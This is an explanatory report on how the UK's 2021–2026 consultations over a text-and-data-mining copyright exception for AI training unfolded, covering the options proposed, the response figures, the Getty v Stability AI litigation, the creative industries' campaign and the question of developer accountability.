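# How the UK text-and-data-mining consultations shaped expectations of AI developer accountability

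## Text and data mining, copyright and what accountability means

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data to find patterns. A computer usually has to copy the material before it can analyse it, and copyright law gives the owner of a work control over copying. Companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models need to mine billions of items of training data, and much of that data is under copyright.

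Between 2021 and 2026, UK governments twice proposed a text and data mining (TDM) exception that would have let AI developers copy protected works for training without the owner's permission. The creative industries led the opposition, and ministers backed down both times, most recently in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ("the March 2026 report"). The law on commercial AI training stayed as it was. It is less clear whether the consultations changed what people in Britain expect AI developers to answer for, and to whom.

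In the copyright dispute, right holders, the people and companies that own copyright, wanted to know what developers had taken, how they had got it, and who could check. Politicians and researchers who worry about safety put much the same questions to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. This similarity is only weak evidence that one debate shaped the other, since two debates about the same companies will tend to raise the same questions. Stronger evidence would be, for example, a minister or a parliamentary committee citing the copyright dispute as a reason for a rule on frontier AI.

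### Copyright, exceptions and licences

If a photographer in Leeds puts a picture of a flooded street on her website, the main UK statute, the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, lets her decide who may copy it, distribute copies or put it online. Her right covers the creative choices in the picture, such as the framing and the light, but not the facts, so anybody may report that the street flooded or photograph the same street. This distinction between expression and fact matters in AI cases because developers argue that a model picks up patterns and relationships, which copyright does not protect.

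Most people who want to use the picture need a licence, which is permission on agreed terms, usually for payment. Picture agencies such as Getty Images, one of the largest, earn their money by selling licences. Getty displays its photographs online with a watermark and supplies an unmarked copy to customers who buy a licence.

Parliament has made exceptions that allow some uses without a licence, including quotation, teaching and the work of libraries. These exceptions tend to be narrow. For example, the one for reporting current events excludes photographs. According to the Intellectual Property Office's official guidance, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), the aim is to stop newspapers reproducing their competitors' pictures. Treaties also require that an exception apply only to certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the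 right holder's legitimate interests.

### One photograph, copied several times

An AI developer that trains on the Leeds photograph will probably copy it more than once, and the legal position can differ each time.

The picture first has to be collected into a dataset, often by someone other than the developer. Common Crawl, a widely used collection, stores copies of billions of web pages. The LAION datasets, which pair images with captions, hold only links to the images. Anyone who compiles a dataset in the UK will probably make copies. Even a list of links may infringe copyright if it opens a work to a "new public" that could not otherwise have reached it.

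A developer working from a list of links then has to download the files. The High Court recorded in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, downloaded every image in its dataset and stored the copies on Amazon's servers. This is the easiest stage to classify, because section 17 of the 1988 Act defines copying to include storing a work electronically in any medium. A developer who downloads a copyrighted picture in the UK therefore infringes copyright unless it has a licence or an exception applies.

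During pre-processing, engineers remove duplicates and harmful material and put the files into a common format. For image models, they often also run each picture through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses it into a much shorter set of numbers. A compressed version is still a copy if it preserves the photographer's creative expression. The UK Government acknowledged that there is debate about whether these numbers do.

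During training, the software adds random noise to the compressed picture and has the model predict that noise, with the caption as a guide. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction slightly better. It processes many images in each batch, so any one photograph has only a small influence on the result. On every pass, though, the graphics processors hold a temporary copy of the picture in memory, and section 17 covers transient copies too. Some developers rely on a separate exception for temporary copying, section 28A, which applies only if they meet several conditions. A developer may also fine-tune the finished model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of material, which involves further copying.

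*Retrieval.* Many AI assistants look things up while they answer, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks about flooding in Leeds, the assistant may download the photographer's page. This copy is separate from training, so a company could make it even if it had kept her picture out of its training data.

### Does the trained model contain the picture?

All of these copies are outside the model, and the developer could delete them once training ends. The weights would remain, and it is harder to settle whether they contain a copy of anything.

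The argument that model weights do not contain copies of the training images starts with file size. One of the datasets used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion is about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes. Professor Brox, an expert witness in the Getty case, pointed out that a file roughly 64,000 times smaller than the dataset cannot store all the training images. On this view, the weights record statistical patterns that link words to visual features, and the model generates new pictures from those patterns.

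A model cannot store all its training images, according to this arithmetic, but it could store a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data. Engineers call this memorisation and try to avoid it. They think its main cause is repetition, especially of images that do not resemble much else in the dataset. If the Leeds photograph appeared on one website, the model very likely kept nothing recognisable of it, but memorisation is much more likely if hundreds of news sites ran it.

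Whether a model contains a copy of a work can depend on the model and on the work. The judge in the Getty case held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, but Getty had not alleged that the weights contained any of its photographs. Getty has appealed the ruling. In a German case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them.

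### The exception Britain already has

UK law has had a TDM exception since 2014, when *The Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations* (2014) added section 29A to the 1988 Act. It lets a person copy a whole work in order to carry out "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work", on three main conditions:

- The person must have lawful access to the work. Researchers still have to pay for their journal and archive subscriptions.
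- The sole purpose must be non-commercial research.
- A sufficient acknowledgement must go with the copy, unless that is impossible for practical or other reasons.

A university researcher studying how photographers depict floods could therefore copy the Leeds picture along with 50,000 others. Section 29A would make any clause in the archive's contract forbidding this unenforceable. The researcher could not pass the copies to a colleague elsewhere without the owner's authorisation, or use them for anything but the research.

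The section 29A exception does not cover a company training a commercial image generator. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for the university's own researchers, rules out mining for any "directly or indirectly profit-making purpose". The position is less clear if a university trains a model under the exception and a company later wants to sell it. The restrictions in section 29A apply to the copies, and Sheffield advises that researchers can normally share their findings, such as data on word frequencies. Deciding whether the model is a finding or a copy again raises the question of what its weights contain, and section 29A has no rule for this case.

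In both rounds of proposals, the government sought to extend the copyright exception beyond non-commercial mining. In 2022 it said it would allow mining for any purpose, and one of the four options in its 2024 consultation was a broad exception from which right holders could opt out.

### Whose law applies

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where somebody makes a copy determines whether the copy is lawful. If a developer downloads the Leeds photograph to a server in Virginia, American law governs the photographer's complaint about that download. Developers there usually claim fair use, a defence that judges assess case by case, weighing factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. By March 2026 more than 70 AI copyright cases had reportedly begun in American courts, and the scope of the defence remained unsettled.

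Getty sued Stability AI, which is incorporated in England, in London for copying millions of photographs. It had to drop its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Section 27 of the 1988 Act offers an indirect route to models trained abroad, since it treats an imported article as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. But the High Court held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, so this route depends on whether the model's weights have ever contained one.

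Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models abroad, usually in the United States. British law therefore most easily reaches the smaller-scale copying that happens later, when a British start-up fine-tunes another firm's model or a service retrieves documents in the UK. Small firms also find it harder than large ones to move their copying to a country with more permissive rules. A strict UK rule can bind a small British company while the developer of the model it builds on trains under another country's law.

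### What accountability means

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the loose everyday use of the word, often as a compliment for organisations that behave well, and it can be checked against the facts.

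Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, so applying the definition to a private company takes it beyond its original use. It carries over without much strain, because the definition turns on the relationship and Bovens counts courts among the forums. This is how it applies to a developer that trained on the Leeds photograph:

| Element | For the developer |
|---|---|
| Actor | The company that copied the picture and trained the model |
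| Forum | A court, in whichever country the company made its copies; no UK regulator has the job |
| Duty to explain | None towards the photographer under UK law, unless she sues |
| Questions and judgement | Cross-examination and a ruling, if the case gets that far |
| Consequences | Damages or an order to stop; perhaps bad publicity |

The duty to explain is the weak point, because nobody has to tell the photographer that her work was copied, and she cannot easily sue over copying she does not know about. Even a company with Getty's resources struggled. In a later ruling in the same case, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge remarked that Getty had pursued its training claims to closing submissions "at vast expense" before abandoning them.

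Publishing a list of training sources would not be enough to fix this. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since a document on a website does not oblige its author to answer questions from anyone in particular. Accountability also requires some possibility of consequences, though these can be informal and need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still expose a failure that Parliament then acts on.

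### What a consultation is

In a UK government consultation, the government publishes proposals and questions, anybody may answer before a deadline, and the government then publishes a response. The first of the two copyright consultations closed in early January 2022. That June, the government published the responses of 61 participants and its own position, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022). The second ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses.

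Ministers are expected to consider the responses to a consultation properly before they decide, but they do not have to follow the majority, adopt the option they said they preferred, or legislate at all. They can also abandon a decision after announcing it, as they did with the 2022 plan. Because respondents choose whether to take part, their answers are not a representative sample of opinion. Most of the responses to the 2024 consultation came from the creative industries' side, and many repeated or built on template letters. The government's obligation to produce the March 2026 report came from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, not from the consultation.

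Bovens distinguishes consultation, which gathers views before a decision, from accountability, in which an actor accounts for what it has already done. AI companies responded to the 2024 consultation by choice, did not have to explain their past copying, and faced no penalty for leaving questions blank.

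## What UK governments proposed between 2021 and 2026

Conservative ministers ran the first copyright consultation and Labour ministers ran the second. In between, the Conservatives tried and failed to get right holders and AI developers to agree a voluntary code.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022 | First consultation, with five options for TDM |
| 28 June 2022 | Ministers choose an exception for any purpose, with no opt-out |
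| 1 February 2023 | George Freeman, the science minister, tells MPs it will not go ahead |
| March 2023 | The government promises a code of practice by the summer |
| February 2024 | The government concedes that the talks on the code have failed |
| 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | Second consultation, with four options; ministers prefer an exception with an opt-out |
| 15 December 2025 | Progress statement, with the first count of responses |
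| 18 March 2026 | Ministers drop their preferred option and do not choose another |

### A plan with no opt-out

The first consultation covered patents for inventions devised by AI and copyright in works that a computer generates without a human author, as well as TDM. It closed on 7 January 2022, according to The IPKat's *UK Government will introduce a new text and data mining copyright exception* (2022). Ministers restated their aims in their response to it, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2022). They wanted to encourage AI innovation for the public good and to preserve the central role of intellectual property in promoting human creativity. They had offered five options for TDM:

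- Option 0: leave the law alone.
- Option 1: make licensing easier.
- Option 2: extend the existing research exception to commercial research.
- Option 3: allow TDM for any purpose, with an opt-out for right holders.
- Option 4: allow TDM for any purpose, with no opt-out.

The government received 88 written submissions, and 65 respondents expressed a preference on TDM. The Kluwer Copyright Blog puts the second figure at 61, which matches the number who took a view on computer-generated works. Right holders mostly wanted no change or better licensing, though some could accept a limited exception that still let them charge commercial users. People who mined text and data wanted a wider exception, because licences were expensive and finding every right holder was hard. Almost nobody on either side submitted figures.

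In June 2022 ministers chose option 4, the widest, as "the most supportive of AI and wider innovation". Anyone mining data would save the time of getting permission from many right holders and would pay no licence fee. The EU, Japan and Singapore already had exceptions, and ministers believed these encouraged AI developers to locate there. They presented the new exception as a use of the UK's post-Brexit freedom and said it would make the country a more competitive place to mine data. They expected researchers, journalists, small businesses and cultural institutions to benefit too.

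Ministers acknowledged that right holders would no longer be able to charge for TDM licences in the UK or contract out of the exception. Their main protection would be the requirement for lawful access. The Leeds photographer could put her pictures behind a paywall and charge for entry, but a subscriber could then mine them for any purpose. If she left them on an open website, any AI developer could mine them for free.

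The government gave no separate reason for not choosing option 3, an exception with an opt-out, but it reported some of the difficulties respondents had raised. Users said an opt-out would have to be entirely machine-readable, some right holders objected that it put the burden on them, and many respondents thought it was too early to judge the EU's version. Two and a half years later, the government made an exception with an opt-out its preferred option.

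### The withdrawal and the failed code

Equity, the performers' union, warned of "catastrophic implications" for performers, according to The Stage's *Government urged to rethink catastrophic data mining exemption plans*. It objected that anyone could mine publicly available recordings for free and use them to generate new material. By 14 November 2022 ministers had softened their tone. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2022), Freeman still defended the plan's purpose, but he recognised the creative industries' concerns and promised to talk to those affected.

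On 17 January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended that the Intellectual Property Office pause the changes immediately, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and the creative industries* reports that the committee called the changes "misguided" and thought they took too little account of the harm to the creative industries.

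Two weeks later, in a Westminster Hall debate on AI and creative workers, Freeman told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". John Spellar, a Labour MP, asked whether this was now government policy. Freeman answered that he and Julia Lopez, the minister responsible for media and data, agreed on it, but that the formal process of clearing it with other ministers was still under way.

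His explanation was mostly about how the government had handled the plan. In his view, officials should have anticipated the huge response to the proposals before announcing them, and the government had published them during political turmoil. He also thought there was too little data on new revenue streams and on which parts of the market were working.

Freeman said the Intellectual Property Office had asked the right questions, and that researchers in the life and social sciences were struggling to find out whose permission they needed for material on the internet. He also pointed to wider exceptions in other countries. Damian Collins, a Conservative former chair of the Commons culture committee, replied that none was as wide as the British plan. The closest was Singapore's, and Singapore is not a net exporter of music. Later in the debate Freeman said people needed to be able to opt out,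 license their work and negotiate terms.

About six weeks later the government tried a voluntary approach. In March 2023, responding to a review of digital regulation by Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, it promised that the Intellectual Property Office would produce a code of practice by the summer. An AI firm that signed up could expect right holders to offer it a reasonable licence, and right holders would get protections such as labels on AI output. Ministers said they might legislate if the two sides could not agree.

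The office brought representatives of both sides together, but they did not agree a code that summer. In February 2024, in its response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper, the government conceded that the group would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code. It did not explain which terms had divided them. Ministers said they would lead further talks themselves, but the government had not legislated by the time it lost the general election in July 2024.

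### The second consultation's four options

The Labour government opened the 2024 consultation on 17 December. It had three objectives, which it repeated a year later in the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025):

- **Control:** right holders should be able to control how AI models use their work, license it and seek payment.
- **Access:** AI developers should be able to train on large volumes of online content easily and lawfully.
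- **Transparency:** the law should be clear to the people who use it, and they should know more about which works developers train on and about what AI models produce.

There were again several options, with different numbering from 2021:

- Option 0 was to do nothing. A company copying the Leeds photograph in the UK to train a commercial model would still need a licence.
- Option 1 was to strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in all cases. Since UK law already requires one for most commercial copying, the main additions would be measures such as disclosure rules. The consultation also asked how the law should treat models trained abroad.
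- Option 2 was a broad TDM exception with no opt-out, much like the abandoned 2022 plan.
- Option 3 was a broad TDM exception with an opt-out, accompanied by rules on transparency. A developer could copy the photograph from an open website unless the photographer had reserved her rights in a form that machines could read.

Ministers preferred option 3 as a balance between right holders and AI developers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK Government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). Only this option addressed every objective. Its exception would give developers access, its opt-out would give right holders control, and its accompanying rules would cover transparency. Option 2 offered right holders little control, and options 0 and 1 did nothing to widen access.

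The government modelled its proposal on the EU's general TDM exception and counted alignment with EU law as an advantage. It also said it would provide more certainty than the EU had about which opt-outs were valid, and that it would not go ahead unless it was confident the exception would meet its objectives. The opt-out was basically the same idea that ministers had not chosen in 2022. The Intellectual Property Office worked on both consultations, so some continuity is likely, but the resemblance does not show that the first consultation produced the second proposal.

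### What the responses showed

Of the 11,520 responses to the 2024 consultation, 10,110 came through Citizen Space, the government's online survey service, and 1,410 by email. The government promised that a person would read every one without the help of AI. It assigned about 80 intellectual property officials and analysts to the job. (In 2023 Freeman had suggested using digital technology to find patterns in consultation responses.)

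The government has published two sets of results:

| Option | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| 2: exception without opt-out | 0.5% | The lowest support of the four |

The December figures covered only people who responded through Citizen Space, where they could choose their preferred option in a multiple-choice question. The UK Government explained that officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had emailed for the March figures, although some had not stated one.

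If each set of percentages is a share of all the responses it covers, a rough estimate is that about three in ten emails supported option 1 and about the same proportion supported option 0 (no change). Most of the rest either had no clear preference or did not fit the four options. According to the December statement, the emails generally reflected the same sentiments as the online answers. This is true of the exception, which few emails supported, but people who emailed were much more likely than online respondents to choose no change over option 1.

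The difference matters less than it seems, because neither option would give the UK a new exception. Together they had 95% support in the December count and 91% in March. Many supporters of option 1 also said they were content with existing copyright law and wanted it to be easier to enforce.

Support divided largely by sector, so the totals depend on who chose to respond. Most respondents from the creative industries wanted licensing in all cases. Most from the technology sector, including AI developers, favoured option 2 or 3. Option 3 was unpopular with several of the large developers it was meant to help, because they thought so many right holders would opt out that the exception would have little effect. Other large developers supported it, some with modifications, as a compromise that would align the UK with the EU.

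### What ministers dropped in March 2026

While the 2024 consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament, where peers pressed for a duty on developers to disclose their training data. The resulting Act required the government to publish a progress statement, an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI. The government published the last two on 18 March 2026.

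In its March 2026 report, the government said that option 3 was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, went slightly further the same day in a written statement to Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), saying that the government no longer had a preferred option. She said that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out plan and that "we have listened". She also rejected the idea that Britain had to choose between its creative industries and its AI sector.

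Ministers also decided not to pursue option 2 "at this time". They thought it was the option most likely to bring the training of large models to Britain, but also the greatest risk to right holders' income. They decided against two changes from option 1. They would not narrow the existing exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research, which they did not regard as significant obstacles to licensing. They also decided that, while Getty's appeal was pending, they would not extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because some developers might withdraw their models from the UK. Existing copyright law therefore stayed in place, as under option 0, but with a programme of further work.

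The government said it would gather evidence on a narrower exception for scientific research, and perhaps for public-interest purposes such as finding harmful content online. A laboratory searching for a new drug might be able to mine papers it had lawfully obtained, but a company could not use the exception to train a general-purpose model or a music generator. The exception could explicitly exclude pirated copies. Some respondents had suggested a broad exception with compulsory payment, which India was considering. Ministers agreed to look at other approaches but doubted that anyone could set a price that all sides thought fair.

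The government postponed most of the measures that right holders wanted. It would develop best practice on input transparency with industry and then consider whether to legislate. It would keep technical standards and licensing under review without intervening for now, and would consider oversight by a regulator if it legislated on transparency or other measures. According to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the government had no current plans to amend copyright legislation two months later, on 15 May. The Law Gazette reported that a final decision would come within 12 months, but Kendall's statement set no such deadline.

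The clearest proposal to change the law concerned computer-generated works. In 2022 ministers kept copyright protection for works without a human author because there was no evidence that it was harmful. In 2026 ministers proposed removing this protection, as there was no evidence of its benefits, while keeping protection for works that people make with AI assistance.

### The work ministers promised instead

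Kendall set out four areas for further work:

- A consultation in the summer of 2026 on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a real person's voice or face. The options included a new personality right.
- A taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn.
- A review of the ways creators can control their work online, covering technical standards and best practice on input transparency.
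- A working group on whether the government should help independent creators and small creative organisations to license their work.

The consultation on digital replicas did not open that summer. On 1 September the government was still saying it would hold one (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*). At the end of November the culture department said the consultation would begin before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). By then, Equity had organised an open letter from leading actors calling for personality rights.

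*Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament by Edward Phelan, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. It passed 10,000 signatures, which required the government to respond. On 27 August the government replied that its review of creator control was considering what developers could reasonably provide and what creators would find useful, and that the review would inform a decision on whether to legislate.

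Responsibility for the policy had become unclear after a reorganisation of government departments. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, asked the creative industries minister which department was now in charge. She also asked when the review of creator control would appear, how far the labelling taskforce had got and whether its interim report was still due that autumn.

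### Whether it was right to wait

The best argument for the government's decision not to legislate in March 2026 is that it had little evidence and that the law abroad was about to change. It did not know how far copyright was holding back AI in Britain or, despite examining the question in its impact assessment, whether an exception would attract significant investment. American courts had yet to settle how far fair use covers training. The EU's top court had been asked to interpret the European exception, and the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models had been in force only since August 2025. Australia had ruled out a TDM exception in October 2025, and India had yet to respond to its own consultation on compulsory licensing, which had closed in February 2026. If Britain had legislated then, it might have copied a foreign rule just before a court changed its meaning. The first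 round also showed the risk of haste, since ministers chose the widest exception in 2022 with almost no figures and abandoned it seven months later.

The argument against waiting is that it favours the companies that are already copying. A developer that trains abroad can still offer its models in Britain, and UK law does not require it to tell a photographer whether her picture was in the training data. While ministers gather evidence, developers can train new models on more unlicensed work, and right holders who do not know which works were used will find it hard to negotiate a price. Dinenage came close to this argument in October when she noted that the technology was developing quickly while the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. Equity had welcomed the March decision as a "pause", according to Left Foot Forward's *Equity welcomes government's shift in AI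 copyright policy* (2026), but wanted a firm commitment to copyright to follow.

The case against delay is much stronger for disclosure than for the copyright exception. Right holders had asked ministers not to create a new exception, so delaying it gave them most of what they wanted. That delay could also hurt some developers, because a small British firm that cannot easily train abroad remains bound by the existing law. Right holders do lose from a delay on disclosure, and thin evidence is a weaker reason for waiting. The government said that it could not fully assess the licensing market because so little about the deals was public, and it acknowledged that developers often disclose little about their training sources. A disclosure rule would not reveal the terms of every deal, but it would supply some of the missing evidence.

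Ministers also had a reason to wait on disclosure, because California's rules had been in force for less than three months and Britain could learn from them and from the EU's before writing its own. UK right holders could also use what developers disclosed under those rules. This was a good reason for a short delay, but the government set no date for deciding whether to legislate on disclosure, and it had already missed its date for consulting on digital replicas.

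## The creative industries' case for permission and payment

Opponents of a TDM exception base their case on consent. A UK photographer owns the copyright in her picture from the moment she takes it, without having to register it, and can refuse a request to copy it without giving a reason. The 2022 plan would have removed her right to refuse copying for TDM, and the 2024 plan would have allowed it unless she objected.

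In August 2024 the Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition of unions and trade associations with over 500,000 members between them, sent a letter refusing permission to train AI models on members' work unless the creators had agreed a licence. The letter was not strictly necessary, because under existing law silence already counts as refusal. The British Copyright Council, an umbrella body, told ministers in *AI and Copyright Consultation 2024* that it agreed with Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who used to work at Stability AI, that only "opt-in consent" would be fair to both right holders and AI companies.

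Copyright has always had exceptions, so consent alone cannot settle the matter. A critic can quote a novel and a university researcher can mine it without the novelist's permission. Rights holders therefore have to show why commercial AI training should need permission when those uses do not.

### Copying whole works and competing with their authors

Much of the creative industries' evidence appears in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, published on 6 March 2026. An AI developer copies a whole novel, whereas a critic copies only a few lines. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University, told the committee that the method of copying hardly matters because copyright applies to any unauthorised use of a protected work.

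The US Copyright Office has rejected some developers' argument that a model learns from books much as a person does. It reasoned that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect digital copies and can produce models that create competing works at "superhuman speed and scale". The committee also refused to describe training as learning.

Medical researchers who mine journal papers under section 29A copy whole works, as AI developers do, so right holders mainly argue that generative AI competes with them. The Association of Photographers told the committee that more than 58% of the photographers in a survey had lost work to generative AI. The Society of Authors reported that 86% of authors said AI had reduced their earnings and that 57% no longer saw writing as a sustainable career. The streaming service Deezer said in January 2026 that it was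 receiving 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 39% of all uploads.

The surveys came from organisations that campaign on the issue, and people who have lost work have more reason to answer them, so the percentages may overstate the damage across each profession. Deezer's figure is a share of uploads, which could be much larger than the share of listening. Still, there are documented cases of substitution, such as companies using synthetic voices in place of voice actors.

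Licensing would not prevent the competition. An image generator trained entirely on licensed pictures might take just as many commissions from the Leeds photographer, although she would have had a choice about helping to build it, and perhaps a fee. Copyright does not protect her style either. Witnesses told the committee about an AI project that cloned the vocal style of the Welsh rock band Holding Absence and gained millions of Spotify streams within months. Somebody could do that without copying a substantial part of any one song, so the committee recommended separate protection against imitation. The loss of income is a good reason to pay the people whose work went into the models, but a weaker reason to expect a licensing rule to save their jobs.

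### Is the law already adequate?

Witnesses from the creative industries all said that UK law already requires a licence for commercial training. The Independent Society of Musicians blamed "the lack of effective enforcement". The British Copyright Council agreed and supported none of the government's four options, though option 1 came closest. It mainly wanted to keep the existing law and add disclosure rules that were enforced, and it objected that ministers had tied such rules to the exception in option 3. It also pointed out that some developers do get licences in advance, so it must be possible to find the copyright owners.

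The Lords committee also argued that developers would not need a new exception if they were sure that the existing ones covered commercial training. This is a reasonable inference, although a company might want a clear statute to avoid even a lawsuit it expected to win.

The argument about compliance is strong for copying in Britain but much weaker for the largest models, because their developers say they train them abroad, where the 1988 Act does not apply. The British Copyright Council responded by proposing a market-access rule, which would require any AI service offered in the UK to comply with UK copyright law wherever it was trained. That would be a large extension of the law. Right holders cannot rely only on the existing rules, because much of the copying they object to falls outside them.

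Newspapers had a more specific worry about research. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, had suggested widening section 29A to cover all research and development before a product reaches the market, with licensing duties from then on. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, replied that developers would be training without consent "at the very stage when rightsholders' leverage matters most". It also thought "market entry" was too vague a test for rightsholders to monitor. The point about leverage is strong, because a publisher can ask for more before a developer has built its model than after.

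### The three-step test

Some right holders argued that a broad exception would breach Britain's treaty obligations. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, both limit the exceptions that a country can make. The limit is known as the three-step test, and an exception has to pass every step:

- **It must apply only in certain special cases.** An exception for mining any work for any purpose looks very general. Its defenders could say that computational analysis is a specific, well-defined activity.
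- **It must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work**, meaning the usual ways in which owners earn money from it. Right holders can now point to a market in AI licences. CREATe had recorded 120 deals worldwide by December 2025. The difficulty is that almost any use becomes a normal way to earn money once somebody starts selling licences for it.
- **It must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests.** This depends on how much income owners would lose and what they would get in return, such as an opt-out or compensation.

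The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), which collects payments for performers, cited the test against option 3. BECS (2025) cited another Berne rule, which bars countries from making copyright depend on a formality such as registration. An opt-out resembles a formality because the photographer would have to act to keep control over mining. The counter-argument is that she would own the copyright even if she did not opt out, and could still sue over other kinds of copying.

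Option 2 had no opt-out, so the rule on formalities would not affect it. It would be more open to challenge under the second and third steps of the three-step test, because an owner whose work was on the open web could not refuse the use or charge for it.

The argument that a broad exception would breach copyright treaties is serious but unproven. Japan, Singapore and the EU have broad exceptions and are bound by the same treaties, so their governments must think such exceptions can comply. BECS only questioned whether option 3 would comply. Even a clear breach would not let a photographer overturn an Act of Parliament.

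### The Lords committee's licensing-first position

The committee took evidence from 21 witnesses, including technology companies, and came down mostly on the side of right holders. Under its "licensing-first" approach, developers would need permission to train on copyrighted work, and the government would concentrate on making permission easier to obtain and enforce. The committee was influenced by the much greater size of the creative industries and by the thin evidence that an exception would bring investment. Its main recommendations were that the government should:

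- state publicly that it will not introduce a commercial TDM exception with an opt-out, as Australia had done for a broad exception;
- publish a final decision within 12 months, and meanwhile say that it expects commercial developers in the UK to get licences;
- put a legal duty on large developers to disclose their training data, and choose a regulator to enforce it;
- protect people against digital replicas and against AI output "in the style of" their work;
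- support common technical standards for reserving rights and labelling AI output;
- favour British AI models whose training data is open to scrutiny;
- make sure that licence income reaches individual creators.

The committee wanted a quick decision because it thought uncertainty was already stopping deals. The Design and Artists Copyright Society, which manages rights for visual artists, had approached image-generation companies about licences, and many had said they would wait for the consultation's outcome. This is one organisation's account, but it is plausible, since few companies will pay for something that may soon be free. A minority of witnesses preferred caution. Alina Trapova, a copyright lecturer at University College London, warned against "regulating for the sake of regulating".

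Twelve days later ministers dropped the opt-out plan as their preferred option and postponed most of the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, UK Music, the trade body for the British music industry, welcomed the reversal but warned that "ruling out bad policy is not the same as establishing a good one". It wants the law to require AI companies to keep records detailed enough for right holders to identify individual works.

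### How the campaign worked

The campaign began before the second consultation opened. In a November briefing, UK Music (2024) called for AI companies to be required to keep training records and for AI-generated products to be labelled. More than 70 organisations joined the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. A membership list published by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, includes Getty Images, the Financial Times and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. The coalition asked the government to enforce copyright through transparency, without weakening copyright in exchange.

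BPI's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes how the record labels' trade body mobilised its members. It held a webinar on 4 February, supplied a draft email for members to send to their MPs, and asked them to oppose option 3 in their consultation responses. For help with their answers, it pointed them to a crib sheet that UK Music had written for individual creators. Over 3,000 responses, more than a quarter of the total, used template letters, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*. The templates suggest that the senders cared about the result and that the creative industries were well organised, but they are weak evidence that the senders had compared the four options.

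The most visible protests came on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. National and regional newspapers ran matching front pages under the slogan "Make It Fair", objecting to a change in the law that would let AI firms use creative work without permission or payment. On the same day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of near-silent studio recordings organised by Newton-Rex. Its 12 track titles together read "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". The Publishers Association, writing on PoliticsHome, asked parliamentarians to press for "considered and evidence-based choices".

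In May 2025 more than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter to the prime minister supporting amendments by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, which would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. AI founders, investors and some academics replied in a letter that the amendments seriously threatened the UK's potential to lead in AI. Ministers eventually dropped the plan that the February protests had opposed, but by December 2026 they had not created the legal duty requested in the May letter.

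### Who would give permission, and who would get the money

The campaign's demand for permission and payment did not specify whose permission developers would need. Many songwriters, authors and actors have signed their rights over to a company, which is then the right holder in law. The day after the consultation opened, the Council Of Music Makers (2024) said that music-makers themselves must give explicit consent, whether a technology company or a right holder wanted to use their work. This demand applied to record labels and music publishers as well as AI developers.

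Authors have a similar dispute with book publishers. The Society of Authors told the Lords committee that AI training is a new right that belongs to the author unless the author licenses it, and that the publisher's share should be like an agent's commission. It knew of authors whose work had gone into AI licensing deals without anyone telling them who had used it or how. In film and television, directors and performers often have to assign all their exclusive rights to a producer, who could then license their work for training without owing them anything extra.

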